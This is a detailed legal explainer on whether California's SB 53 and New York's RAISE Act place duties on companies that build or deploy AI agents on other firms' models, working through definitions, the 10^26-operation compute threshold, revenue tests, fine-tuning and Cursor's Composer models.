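# Do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act reach companies that deploy AI agents?

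## What do the two laws require, and of whom?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) require companies that train the most compute-intensive AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain serious incidents to the state. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

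Companies now use many of these models inside agents. An agent is an AI model connected to tools and software that let it carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. The company that runs an agent often did not train the model inside it, and may never have trained any model. The statutes' definitions of a few terms mostly determine whether that company has duties of its own under the two laws, and whether the company that trained the model has to do anything if the agent does harm.

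### The companies behind an agent

An imaginary furniture shop has a returns agent on its website. When a customer writes that a table arrived with a cracked leg, the agent finds the order, checks the returns policy, books a courier and pays the refund without any involvement from the shop's staff. The company that trained the agent's language model is the model's developer. The software firm that bought access to the model and used it to make the returns product is the agent builder. The shop, which runs the product for its customers, is the deployer, and the customer is the end user.

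The software firm supplies what engineers call a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. On its own, a language model only takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot reach the shop's order database or move money. The scaffold sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools, such as an order lookup, a courier booking and a refund. If the model outputs a request for the order lookup, the scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which may then output a request for the courier. The loop continues until the model produces a closing message to the customer. The model's outputs determine which steps are taken, but the agent builder uses the scaffold to set which steps are possible and which need a person's approval. A refund of $9,000 for a $90 table could therefore come from the model,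 from a faulty refund tool, or from a shop manager who set no upper limit.

One company can hold several of these roles. A model developer that sells a finished agent is also an agent builder, and a big retailer may write its own scaffold.

Both statutes use "deploy" in a special sense. A company deploys a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. In the furniture example, the clearest case is the developer's sale of access to the software firm. One could argue that the software firm deploys the model again when it passes it on to the shop inside a product, but that would have no legal effect under either statute unless the firm is itself a frontier developer.

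### How two states arrived at nearly the same text

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, write that critics objected to its new liability for AI harms, its requirement that developers build a shutdown capability into their models, and its rule that cloud companies check who their customers were. The bill would also have required yearly independent audits and set fines as a share of computing cost, up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

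In his veto statement, Newsom asked for rules based more firmly on evidence about where AI was heading. An expert working group responded with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published that June, which built its principles on the motto "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* how SB 53 applies the motto. Because the companies hold most of the technical expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain powers to check their claims. Scott Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 report, so this explanation comes partly from the people who designed the approach.

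SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047, and its terms changed as it moved through the legislature. An early analysis for a California Assembly committee described a "light-touch" bill that applied only to large developers and set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at 100 deaths. In a later Assembly analysis, the figure was 50, and developers that met only the computing threshold had to publish a short transparency report. The legislature dropped a requirement for outside audits before final passage. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

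New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act in a stricter form in June 2025. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* explains that this version forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required an annual independent audit, defined reportable incidents more broadly, and classified companies by their spending on computing, whereas California uses revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

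New Yorkers call such a follow-up law a chapter amendment. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, this one passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. It replaced the December text with a new article that copies California's definitions almost word for word, and it dropped the audit and the ban on risky deployments. The definitions that decide whether an agent builder or a deployer has duties are now nearly the same in both statutes.

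At the end of November 2026, only California's duties were in force. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, but Cooley points out that both statutes stand until Congress or a court acts. More states may follow. The Paypers, a trade news site, reports that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts at the beginning of 2027 and does require independent audits.

### The duties

The laws define two tiers of companies. A frontier developer is a person, in practice a company, that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the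 previous calendar year.

Two more terms recur throughout the duties. A "catastrophic risk" is, roughly, the risk that a frontier model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. A "critical safety incident" is any of four listed events, including death or injury caused by loss of control of a model.

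The table follows the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became the present RAISE Act. OES is California's Governor's Office of Emergency Services. DIGIT is the office in New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) that implements the RAISE Act.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
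|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework, comply with it, review it yearly | Large frontier developers | The public | Describes how the company "approaches" ten topics | Same ten topics, but describes "in detail" how the company "handles" them |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | The public | Release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and similar facts | Same |
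| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer; for large ones, the ban also covers statements about their framework | Anyone | Yes | Same |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | The state | To OES, normally within 15 days | To DIGIT, normally within 72 hours |
| Send summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | The state | To OES, every three months or on a reasonable schedule that the developer sets | To DIGIT, every three months or on a schedule that DIGIT accepts |
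| Protect whistleblowers | Every frontier developer; large ones also run an anonymous internal channel | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes | No such section |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Large frontier developers | The state | No such duty | To DIGIT, before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state |

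Both laws centre on the framework, which must cover, among other things, how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine what a model does). Each company decides what its framework says on these points and is then legally required to follow it. Neither legislature set a safety standard for any of them.

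"Internal use" in the table means a developer's use of its own models. Developers can use a model extensively in-house before they release it, and the statutes specifically mention the risk that such a model gets around the developer's oversight. This duty does not cover a furniture shop's in-house use of another company's model.

California's whistleblower rules bar a frontier developer from retaliating against covered employees, or silencing them by contract, when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. Covered employees are the few responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents; CalMatters (2025) gives the example of staff at companies like Google and OpenAI. Other employees keep whatever protection California's general whistleblower law gives them. New York's 2025 text had a whistleblower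 section that also covered contractors, but the March rewrite removed it. The state's Attorney General, Letitia James, has since invited workers at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's portal (Mondaq, *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*), but this does not replace the removed section.

### New York's register

The disclosure statement is New York's main addition to the Californian model. The section that creates it, which the state publishes as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), asks for:

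- every name under which the company does business;
- its principal address and its New York offices;
- its significant owners, meaning holders of 5% or more in a private company and 50% or more in a public one;
- three contact persons for government inquiries.

The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or the facts materially change. A company that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. The duty is a little like a licence, but the section gives DIGIT no express power to reject a complete filing. DFS has opened a filing portal and directs large frontier developers to register by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so an agent builder will be able to check whether its supplier is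 one of them.

One sentence in this section is worded more loosely than the rest of the Act. It sets the daily penalty for "any person" who "develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure. The furniture shop might wonder whether running a returns agent counts as operating a model. The answer probably does not matter, because the penalty is for lacking a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. Still, the Act does not define a "large frontier model", and DIGIT could usefully clarify the wording in its rules.

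### Who receives the reports, and who sues

In California, frontier developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which must review them and, from January 2027, publishes an anonymised summary every year. Cal OES has no general power to write rules under SB 53. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where members of the public can report critical safety incidents. New York's law also provides for public reporting, so an agent builder or deployer may report an incident in either state, but neither statute requires it to.

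DIGIT has more power. The statute calls it only "an office" within DFS, but lets it adopt rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office is still small. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September 2026 that Hochul had just announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review companies' frameworks.

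The two states' attorneys general, rather than either office, bring the main penalty cases, and they can sue for civil penalties only against large frontier developers. California's Attorney General also receives reports from covered employees, who can themselves sue over retaliation. In New York, Attorney General James announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026 to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) warns that exposure "extends beyond AI developers to AI deployers and users". That is a fair description of the unit, which will also enforce data-security and chatbot laws that bind ordinary businesses, but not of the RAISE Act.

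### Every duty falls on a frontier developer

Both statutes place each duty in the table on either "a frontier developer" or "a large frontier developer". Neither requires the agent builder or the deployer to file reports, adopt its own framework, or pass information to the model's developer.

Short accounts of the laws tend to blur which companies have which duties. Under New York's statute, revenue counts only once a company has trained a frontier model or begun to. The Paypers leaves out this condition when it defines large frontier developers as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By that definition, a furniture chain with a billion dollars in sales would have to register in New York, which the statute does not require. California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue, but Singer and Phillips-Robins describe this too narrowly,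 as a duty of large developers.

Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that, in general, companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers. Whether that holds for a particular agent builder or deployer depends on what counts as training a frontier model under the definition.

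## Is a company that runs agents on someone else's model a frontier developer?

Running agents on another company's model does not make a company a frontier developer in either state. Both statutes define a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and require that the person has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it. The furniture shop and its software supplier have not trained a model, so neither meets the definition. However, some of the definition's wording is imprecise, and a regulator or an opposing lawyer could try to read it more broadly.

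### What counts as training

New York's Act defines a person as an individual, a company or almost any other organisation outside government, including a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53 does not define the word, but the word must include companies, because the same section measures frontier developers by their revenue. Shops, banks and software firms are all persons, so whether they are frontier developers depends on the training part of the definition.

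Neither statute defines "train". The nearest thing is the definition of a model weight, which California's law describes as a numerical parameter that "is adjusted through training". Engineers use the word the same way, so a process that leaves the weights unchanged is not training. To train a model, a developer runs text through it, measures how far the output is from the desired one, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

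When the shop's agent handles a complaint, the scaffold sends text to the model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. The developer's servers run the model and send text back. This process, called inference, doesn't change the model's weights. The agent builder's own work doesn't change them either. The builder can write long instructions, connect new tools, supply the shop's returns policy or store notes from earlier conversations, but these change only the text that goes into the model. The developer might later train on the shop's conversations, if the contract allows it, but then the developer is doing the training, not the agent builder.

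Davis Wright Tremaine's conclusion applies to companies that only use or build on others' models. An agent builder that further trains another company's model does more than that, so its status needs a separate analysis.

### Does running thousands of agents change the answer?

A large deployer can use a lot of computing power. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter (another word for a weight) for each token, which is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A bank with 10,000 agents, each processing 10 million tokens a day on a model with 400 billion parameters, would use about 8 × 10^22 operations a day and pass 10^26 in about three and a half years.

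Running agents on someone else's model would not make a company a frontier developer. When measuring the computing power used to train a model, both statutes count the first training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or "other material modifications" by the developer. They do not list inference, which is running the trained model, for customers.

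Only computing that trained the model can count toward the total, because the sentence before the list defines a frontier model as one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. A lawyer might argue that the list is open to additions, since the total "shall include" these items and "include" often introduces an open list. Even then, the bank's daily work would not count, because it did not train the model.

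Training and inference are harder to separate inside a developer's own operations. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many trial answers, and the developer uses scores on those answers to change the weights. Producing the answers is technically inference, but it's part of the training and should count toward the threshold. It is less clear whether a developer must also count the computing that another model used to write the training data. This could matter to a developer close to the threshold, but it doesn't affect a bank that only runs agents.

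### Is the agent itself a model?

A more inventive argument starts from the statutory definition of an "artificial intelligence model". It covers any "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that books couriers and pays refunds fits this definition fairly well. So perhaps the whole agent, including its scaffold, is the model, and the software firm that assembled it is the model's developer.

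If a court accepted the first half of that argument, the agent would contain a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and might count as a frontier model itself. The software firm would still not be a frontier developer, because the definition requires that the same person trained the model and used that much computing power to do it. The firm only wrote a scaffold for a model that another company trained.

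The findings in SB 53 suggest a narrow reading, although Section 5 requires courts to construe the act liberally to effectuate its purposes, and one could argue that protecting the public from dangerous agents is such a purpose. The findings discuss developers throughout, and one of them acknowledges that models from smaller companies may come to pose catastrophic risks, in which case "additional legislation may be needed at that time". If the legislature expected to need a new law for small companies that train models, a court is unlikely to apply the present law to a company that trains none. A bill analysis from the California Legislature also quotes a statement that SB 53 "only applies to AI companies that have trained a model" with 10^26 operations.

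### How much training is 10^26 operations?

The computing threshold applies only to foundation models. If the software firm trains its own small model to recognise cracked table legs in photographs, that model would not be a frontier model however much computing went into it, because it is trained on narrow data for one task. In practice, training such a model takes a tiny fraction of the threshold.

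For large language models, engineers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is a rule of thumb. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to compute the model's output and about four more to work out how to change the weights.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24, operations. That is about an eleventh of the threshold, so this model does not make its developer a frontier developer. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the threshold.

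Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold.

The second figure is much less certain than the first. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders estimate them from clues such as the number of chips, the length of the training run and remarks by company staff. If each estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, their product could be off by a factor of four. A published estimate of 5 × 10^25 could then mean a true value anywhere from about 1.3 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, to 2 × 10^26, which is above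 it.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula should use the number of active parameters, which may be a small part of the total. The formula also covers only the main training run, but the threshold is cumulative, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model, although neither stage reaches the threshold alone.

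Under both laws, someone who has "initiated" a training run and "intends to use" enough computing power for it is already a frontier developer. A company that begins a run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations therefore qualifies on the first day. It doesn't have to own the chips, because the test is how much computing power it used. By the same logic, a cloud company that only rents out the chips has not trained the model.

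*California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) says that few models met the threshold in October 2025. It cites a forecast that around 30 models will meet it by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The threshold is the same as in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and ten times the EU AI Act's figure of 10^25. A fixed threshold will cover more developers as training runs grow, and California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. But a deployer that does no training will not be covered just because other companies train more.

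### What the $500 million test does

The revenue test applies only to companies that have already met the compute test, and it counts group revenue from the previous calendar year. Neither law covers a bank with $50 billion in revenue that runs thousands of agents on someone else's model. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents under both laws, but it doesn't have to publish a framework or, in New York, register.

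The revenue test for a large frontier developer counts all gross revenue, whether or not it comes from AI. If a bank that earned more than $500 million last year began to train a frontier model, it would immediately be a large frontier developer, even if all that revenue came from mortgages and card fees. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up that trains frontier models and first passes $500 million in 2026 would become a large frontier developer at the start of 2027.

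The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the thresholds are meant to cover the largest developers and the most dangerous models while sparing smaller companies, and notes that most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that meet both. Neither threshold measures how much a company uses AI, or for what. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, contrasts SB 53 with other state laws aimed at "deployers", such as businesses that use AI tools to deal with customers. Colorado's AI Act, for example, covers systems that make consequential decisions in areas like employment and health care. The bank may well have duties under such laws.

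### An agent builder in the same group as a model developer

Both statutes define an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. So a parent company and its subsidiaries are all affiliates of one another.

SpaceX, for example, owns xAI, which trains the Grok models, and in 2026 it bought Cursor, whose coding agent has run on models from several developers. xAI is a frontier developer, based on Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. Whether it is a large frontier developer depends on the revenue of the whole group, including what SpaceX earns from rockets and satellites and what Cursor earns from programmers.

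Cursor's revenue counts toward making xAI a large frontier developer, but xAI's training does not make Cursor a frontier developer. The affiliate rule appears only in the definition of a large frontier developer, which covers only companies that are already frontier developers. If the legislatures had wanted to treat a whole corporate group as one developer, they could have included affiliates in the definition of a frontier developer too.

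It matters which legal entity trained the model. If SpaceX absorbed xAI and Cursor into a single company, that company would have trained Grok and would also run the coding agent. Even if the companies stay separate, New York's phrase "group of persons acting in concert" could arguably cover them. If xAI trained a new frontier model with the help of Cursor's engineers and data, DIGIT could plausibly treat the two as a group that trained it together. Buying access to Grok, as any outside customer can, would not be enough.

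A developer in such a group "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, but it is unclear under either statute whether a sister company is a third party. The duties fall on xAI in either case. If Cursor is a third party, xAI deploys Grok by giving Cursor access. If it isn't, Cursor's work with Grok may be part of xAI's internal use, which a large frontier developer has to assess and summarise for the state.

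Neither statute defines "control". A majority shareholder surely has it. A harder case is a cloud company that owns a fifth of a model developer's shares and sells the developer most of the computing power it uses. The answer would rarely make much difference, though, because the biggest developers exceed $500 million in annual revenue on their own.

### Which companies are covered?

California has no register of frontier developers. New York will list only large ones that have filed, so a small frontier developer could be covered by both laws without appearing on any list.

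OpenAI and Anthropic are the surest examples of frontier developers. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) lists both as companies that must register in New York before 1 January 2027. Anthropic has also treated itself as covered in California since December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* puts the number of covered companies at roughly five to eight and adds Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The list is plausible, but the reasoning is shaky. The same article claims that no current model meets the threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs. If that were right, hardly any company would be a frontier developer. The claim also conflicts with Meta's own numbers, which put a 2024 model within a factor of three of the threshold. Brookings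 doesn't name xAI, which belongs on the list on Epoch's estimate.

Some of these companies also run agents on models that they did not train. Microsoft, for instance, sells assistants built on OpenAI's models. Training its own frontier model probably does not give Microsoft the trainer's duties for OpenAI's models. A large frontier developer's framework must cover its own frontier models, and the duty to report incidents is limited to those "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". "Its" isn't defined, but it most naturally means the models that the company trained.

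### Does the company have to be in California or New York?

SB 53 has no clause defining its territorial reach. Crowell & Moring expects California to enforce it against companies that sell AI products in the state, wherever they are based, as it does with its other business laws. The Constitution limits how far a state can regulate conduct elsewhere, but a developer that sells access to customers in California would have trouble arguing that it has no connection with the state.

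Section 1425 of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, limits the Act to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". According to the National Law Review, a headquarters outside the state does not by itself exclude a company.

A deployer might worry about the word "operating" in section 1425. Suppose the furniture shop is in Buffalo and its agent calls a model on servers in Virginia. The customers, orders and refunds are all in New York, so the model arguably operates there in part. That would satisfy section 1425, but the section only determines which models the Act applies to. The duties are in other sections, and they fall on the company that trained the model. The shop's use of the agent could therefore help bring that company under New York law without creating any duty for the shop.

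Davis Polk, another law firm, summarises the scope slightly differently, as frontier developers "who develop, deploy, or operate in New York" one or more frontier models. On that wording, the developer itself has to act in the state. This usually makes no difference, because a developer that sells access to New York customers is deploying its model there. It could matter if the developer sells only to an agent builder in Texas, which then sells the finished product to the shop in Buffalo. Under section 1425, it is enough that the model operates in New York. But under the registration duty, no large frontier developer "may develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, so the developer could argue that only its customers operate the model in New York. DIGIT can settle this by rule.

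Section 1426 exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for research in the state. These exemptions probably exist because a university, or a consortium with a large computing centre, might one day train a frontier model itself, so they needn't mean that the Act reaches people who merely use or study models. A university that runs an admissions agent on a commercial model isn't doing research on AI models, so the exemption doesn't cover that use, but the university doesn't need an exemption because it hasn't trained a model.

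SB 53 has no exemption for universities. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, or where federal law preempts it.

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the codified version, still includes New York's daily penalty for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a disclosure. The penalty doesn't affect an ordinary deployer, but it could cause problems for a company that buys a frontier model outright. The section requires a new filing when ownership of a model is transferred, but a buyer that acquires only the weights, and not the company that made them, has not trained the model and so does not fit the definition of a frontier developer. It is uncertain whether DIGIT could require that buyer to register. A customer that pays for access through an API doesn't face this problem because it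 never owns the model.

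## Does fine-tuning a model make an agent builder a frontier developer?

Fine-tuning a model probably does not make an agent builder a frontier developer unless the builder's own training takes more than 10^26 operations. This reading fits the statutes' wording better than the alternative, but it leaves an awkward gap for some very large models.

Some agent builders download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and train it further for their own product. Cursor did this for its coding agent. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor compared several base models and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Cursor first trained it on a large body of data, mostly code. Cursor then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted each coding task several times inside a copy of Cursor's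 scaffold, and Cursor adjusted all the weights according to how good the solutions were.

Cursor therefore trained a model in the ordinary sense. Whether such a company is a frontier developer depends on whose computing power counts.

### Two readings of the compute clause

Both states use the same definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. A frontier model must be trained with a minimum amount of computing power, which includes the original training run as well as fine-tuning and other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company is a frontier developer only if it "used, or intends to use" at least that much computing power to train the model.

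Under what could be called the own-compute reading, only the builder's own training counts toward that condition, so a builder that used F operations is a frontier developer if F is more than 10^26. Under the cumulative reading, the B operations used to train the base model also count, so the builder is a frontier developer if B + F is more than 10^26.

Suppose the software firm behind the returns agent takes a base model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. Both the base model and the fine-tuned model are frontier models. Under the own-compute reading, the firm is not a frontier developer, because it used only 1% of the threshold. Under the cumulative reading, it is a frontier developer, even though it contributed about a third of one percent of the total compute.

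Suppose a coding company takes a base model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 5 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the finished model is a frontier model. On the cumulative reading, the coding company is its frontier developer. On the own-compute reading it isn't, because it used only half the threshold. The company that trained the base isn't a frontier developer either, since it used 6 × 10^25 and never intended to use more. On that reading the model has no frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a transparency report on it or report an incident that it causes.

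This gap could grow. If three unconnected companies each added 9 × 10^25 operations to the same model in turn, the total would be 2.7 × 10^26, and none of them would have duties.

Neither statute defines "the developer" on its own. The words more naturally mean whichever company makes the modification, because the clause refers to "a" preceding foundation model and not to the developer's own. If they meant only the company that trained the base model, the coding company's work wouldn't count toward the total, and its model wouldn't be a frontier model. That reading would close the gap, since there would be no frontier model without a developer, but there would still be no duties. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) avoids the problem by leaving out "the developer" and counting any material modifications "applied to the model".

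### Which reading is better?

The phrase "the person has used" favours the own-compute reading. It would be odd to say that a company that downloads a finished model has used the computing power someone else spent training it. The phrase would also be nearly redundant on the cumulative reading, because every frontier model took more than 10^26 operations by definition and the legislatures could have stopped at "has trained a frontier model". The need to cover unfinished runs, where no frontier model exists yet, explains "intends to use" but not "has used".

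The cumulative reading has a basis in the text. The definition of a frontier developer refers to all the technical specifications for a frontier model, and these count "the original training run" without mentioning who carried it out. The newsletter article *More on SB 53*, written before the bill passed, argues that companies that fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations, because the person who trained the model must be the one who used the computing power. A reader objected in a comment, asking why the original run wouldn't count for someone who fine-tunes the model. One answer is that the counting rule is meant to stop a developer from dividing its own training into stages that each stay below the threshold.

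The bill's history supports the same conclusion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that in July 2025 the bill covered a person who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, with no separate condition about that person's own use of computing power. The legislature added the condition in September. The same committee's analysis of the new text, *SB 53* (2025), describes a frontier developer as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required". The returns firm has no such access and doesn't need it. This is only a paraphrase by committee staff, and having access to computing power is not the same as using it, but it would be a strange description of a rule that covers every fine-tuner.

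The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) quotes supporters of the bill as promising "no burden on smaller companies". That promise deserves less weight because the supporters were evidently describing an earlier version of the bill. They also mention a power that the legislature had already removed, which would have let the Attorney General redefine which companies are covered.

The act's own findings are better evidence. In them, the California Legislature lists the need to warn the public about the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The cumulative reading would burden many of those companies. If the returns firm fine-tuned a model with 400 billion parameters on 20,000 customer emails of 500 tokens each, the formula for training compute gives 2.4 × 10^19 operations, about a four-millionth of the threshold. If training the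 base model took more than 10^26 operations, that fine-tuning would make the firm a frontier developer. A furniture chain with $600 million in revenue that did the same would have to publish a framework and register in New York.

The phrase "other material modifications" plausibly implies that fine-tuning also has to be material before it counts, which would limit this result. But neither statute defines how material a change must be.

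The coding company is a harder case. A company that can pay for 5 × 10^25 operations isn't small, and its model is at the frontier as the legislature defined it. California's instruction to construe the act liberally helps the cumulative reading most here, because leaving a frontier model without a developer would defeat the purpose of a transparency law. A court could still decide that liberal construction doesn't let it ignore the words "the person has used". The legislature also found that it might need further legislation for smaller companies' models, which suggests it was willing to leave some gaps for later.

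A more practical objection to the cumulative reading is that a builder often can't find out how much computing power went into training its base model. Under the own-compute reading, it needs only its own records. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider whether a person can tell before training begins that the law will cover them. That instruction applies to future amendments, so it is weak evidence about the current text, but it suggests the legislature cared about the problem.

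New York's Act has the same two definitions, but the New York State Senate's text has no liberal-construction clause and no finding about sparing smaller companies, so the argument in New York depends mostly on the definitions' wording, unless DIGIT clarifies it by rule. If the coding company and the base model's developer had planned the two stages together, New York could also treat them as a group "acting in concert", and therefore as one person that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Downloading publicly available weights would not be enough to make them such a group.

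Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 expanded compliance guide for frontier AI developers* says that the threshold includes "cumulative compute" across initial training and later fine-tuning, and the Future of Privacy Forum uses nearly the same words. Both describe how to count a model's total compute, but neither discusses a case where one company trained the base model and another fine-tuned it, so citing them for the cumulative reading would be a mistake.

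No court appears to have ruled on the question. A ruling about a small builder may take a long time, since the attorneys general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers. The question could come up sooner in California if a small builder fired a safety engineer for reporting a danger and the engineer sued under SB 53's whistleblower rules. The court would then have to decide whether the builder was a frontier developer.

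Overall, the own-compute reading seems clearly right for the returns firm and somewhat more likely than not for the coding company.

### How close does Cursor come?

Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and users discovered on their own that the model was built on it. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, then said that only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model came from the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same base, in May 2026. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor puts its own share of that model's computing power at 85%.

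These are shares, but one can make a rough estimate of the totals. Kimi K2, the model from which Moonshot made K2.5, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026). With 32 billion active parameters, that gives

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations.

Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5 Review 2026* (2026) attributes 7.5% of Composer 2.5's computing to Kimi K2 and another 7.5% to K2.5. If that's right, developing K2.5 from K2 took about as much computing as K2 itself, and the base model, K2.5, took about 6 × 10^24 operations in total. Composer 2 would then have taken about 2.4 × 10^25 in total, and Composer 2.5 about 4 × 10^25, of which Cursor contributed 3.4 × 10^25.

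On these figures, neither model is a frontier model, so Composer doesn't make Cursor a frontier developer under either reading. But the estimate is uncertain, because the breakdown comes from a vendor's blog and Cursor may have measured its shares in chip time or cost, which might not match the number of operations. For Composer 2.5 to pass the threshold, the actual total would have to be 2.5 times the estimate.

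The choice of reading matters less when a builder does most of the training itself, as Cursor's figures show. If the builder's share of the total training compute is s, the two readings give different results only when the total is between 10^26 and 10^26 / s. With a share of 85%, the upper limit is about 1.18 × 10^26, so the choice would matter for a model like Composer 2.5 only if its total fell within that narrow range. For the returns firm, whose share is a third of one percent, the upper limit is about 3 × 10^28.

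The problem shouldn't arise for Cursor's next model, because it isn't built on another company's model. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor is training it from scratch with SpaceX, using ten to twenty times the computing power of earlier Cursor models. On the estimates above, that would be between 2.4 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^26, which is over the threshold on either reading. The remaining question would be whether Cursor, its sister company xAI, or both trained it.

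Builders of specialised agents could also argue that their models aren't foundation models, however much computing went into them, because the laws cover only models "designed for generality of output". Cursor, for example, describes Composer 2 as specialised entirely in coding. I doubt this argument would work for a coding agent, because it also answers questions, writes plans and searches the web, and its base model was general. The argument would be weaker still for Cursor's next model, which the company intends to be useful beyond coding.

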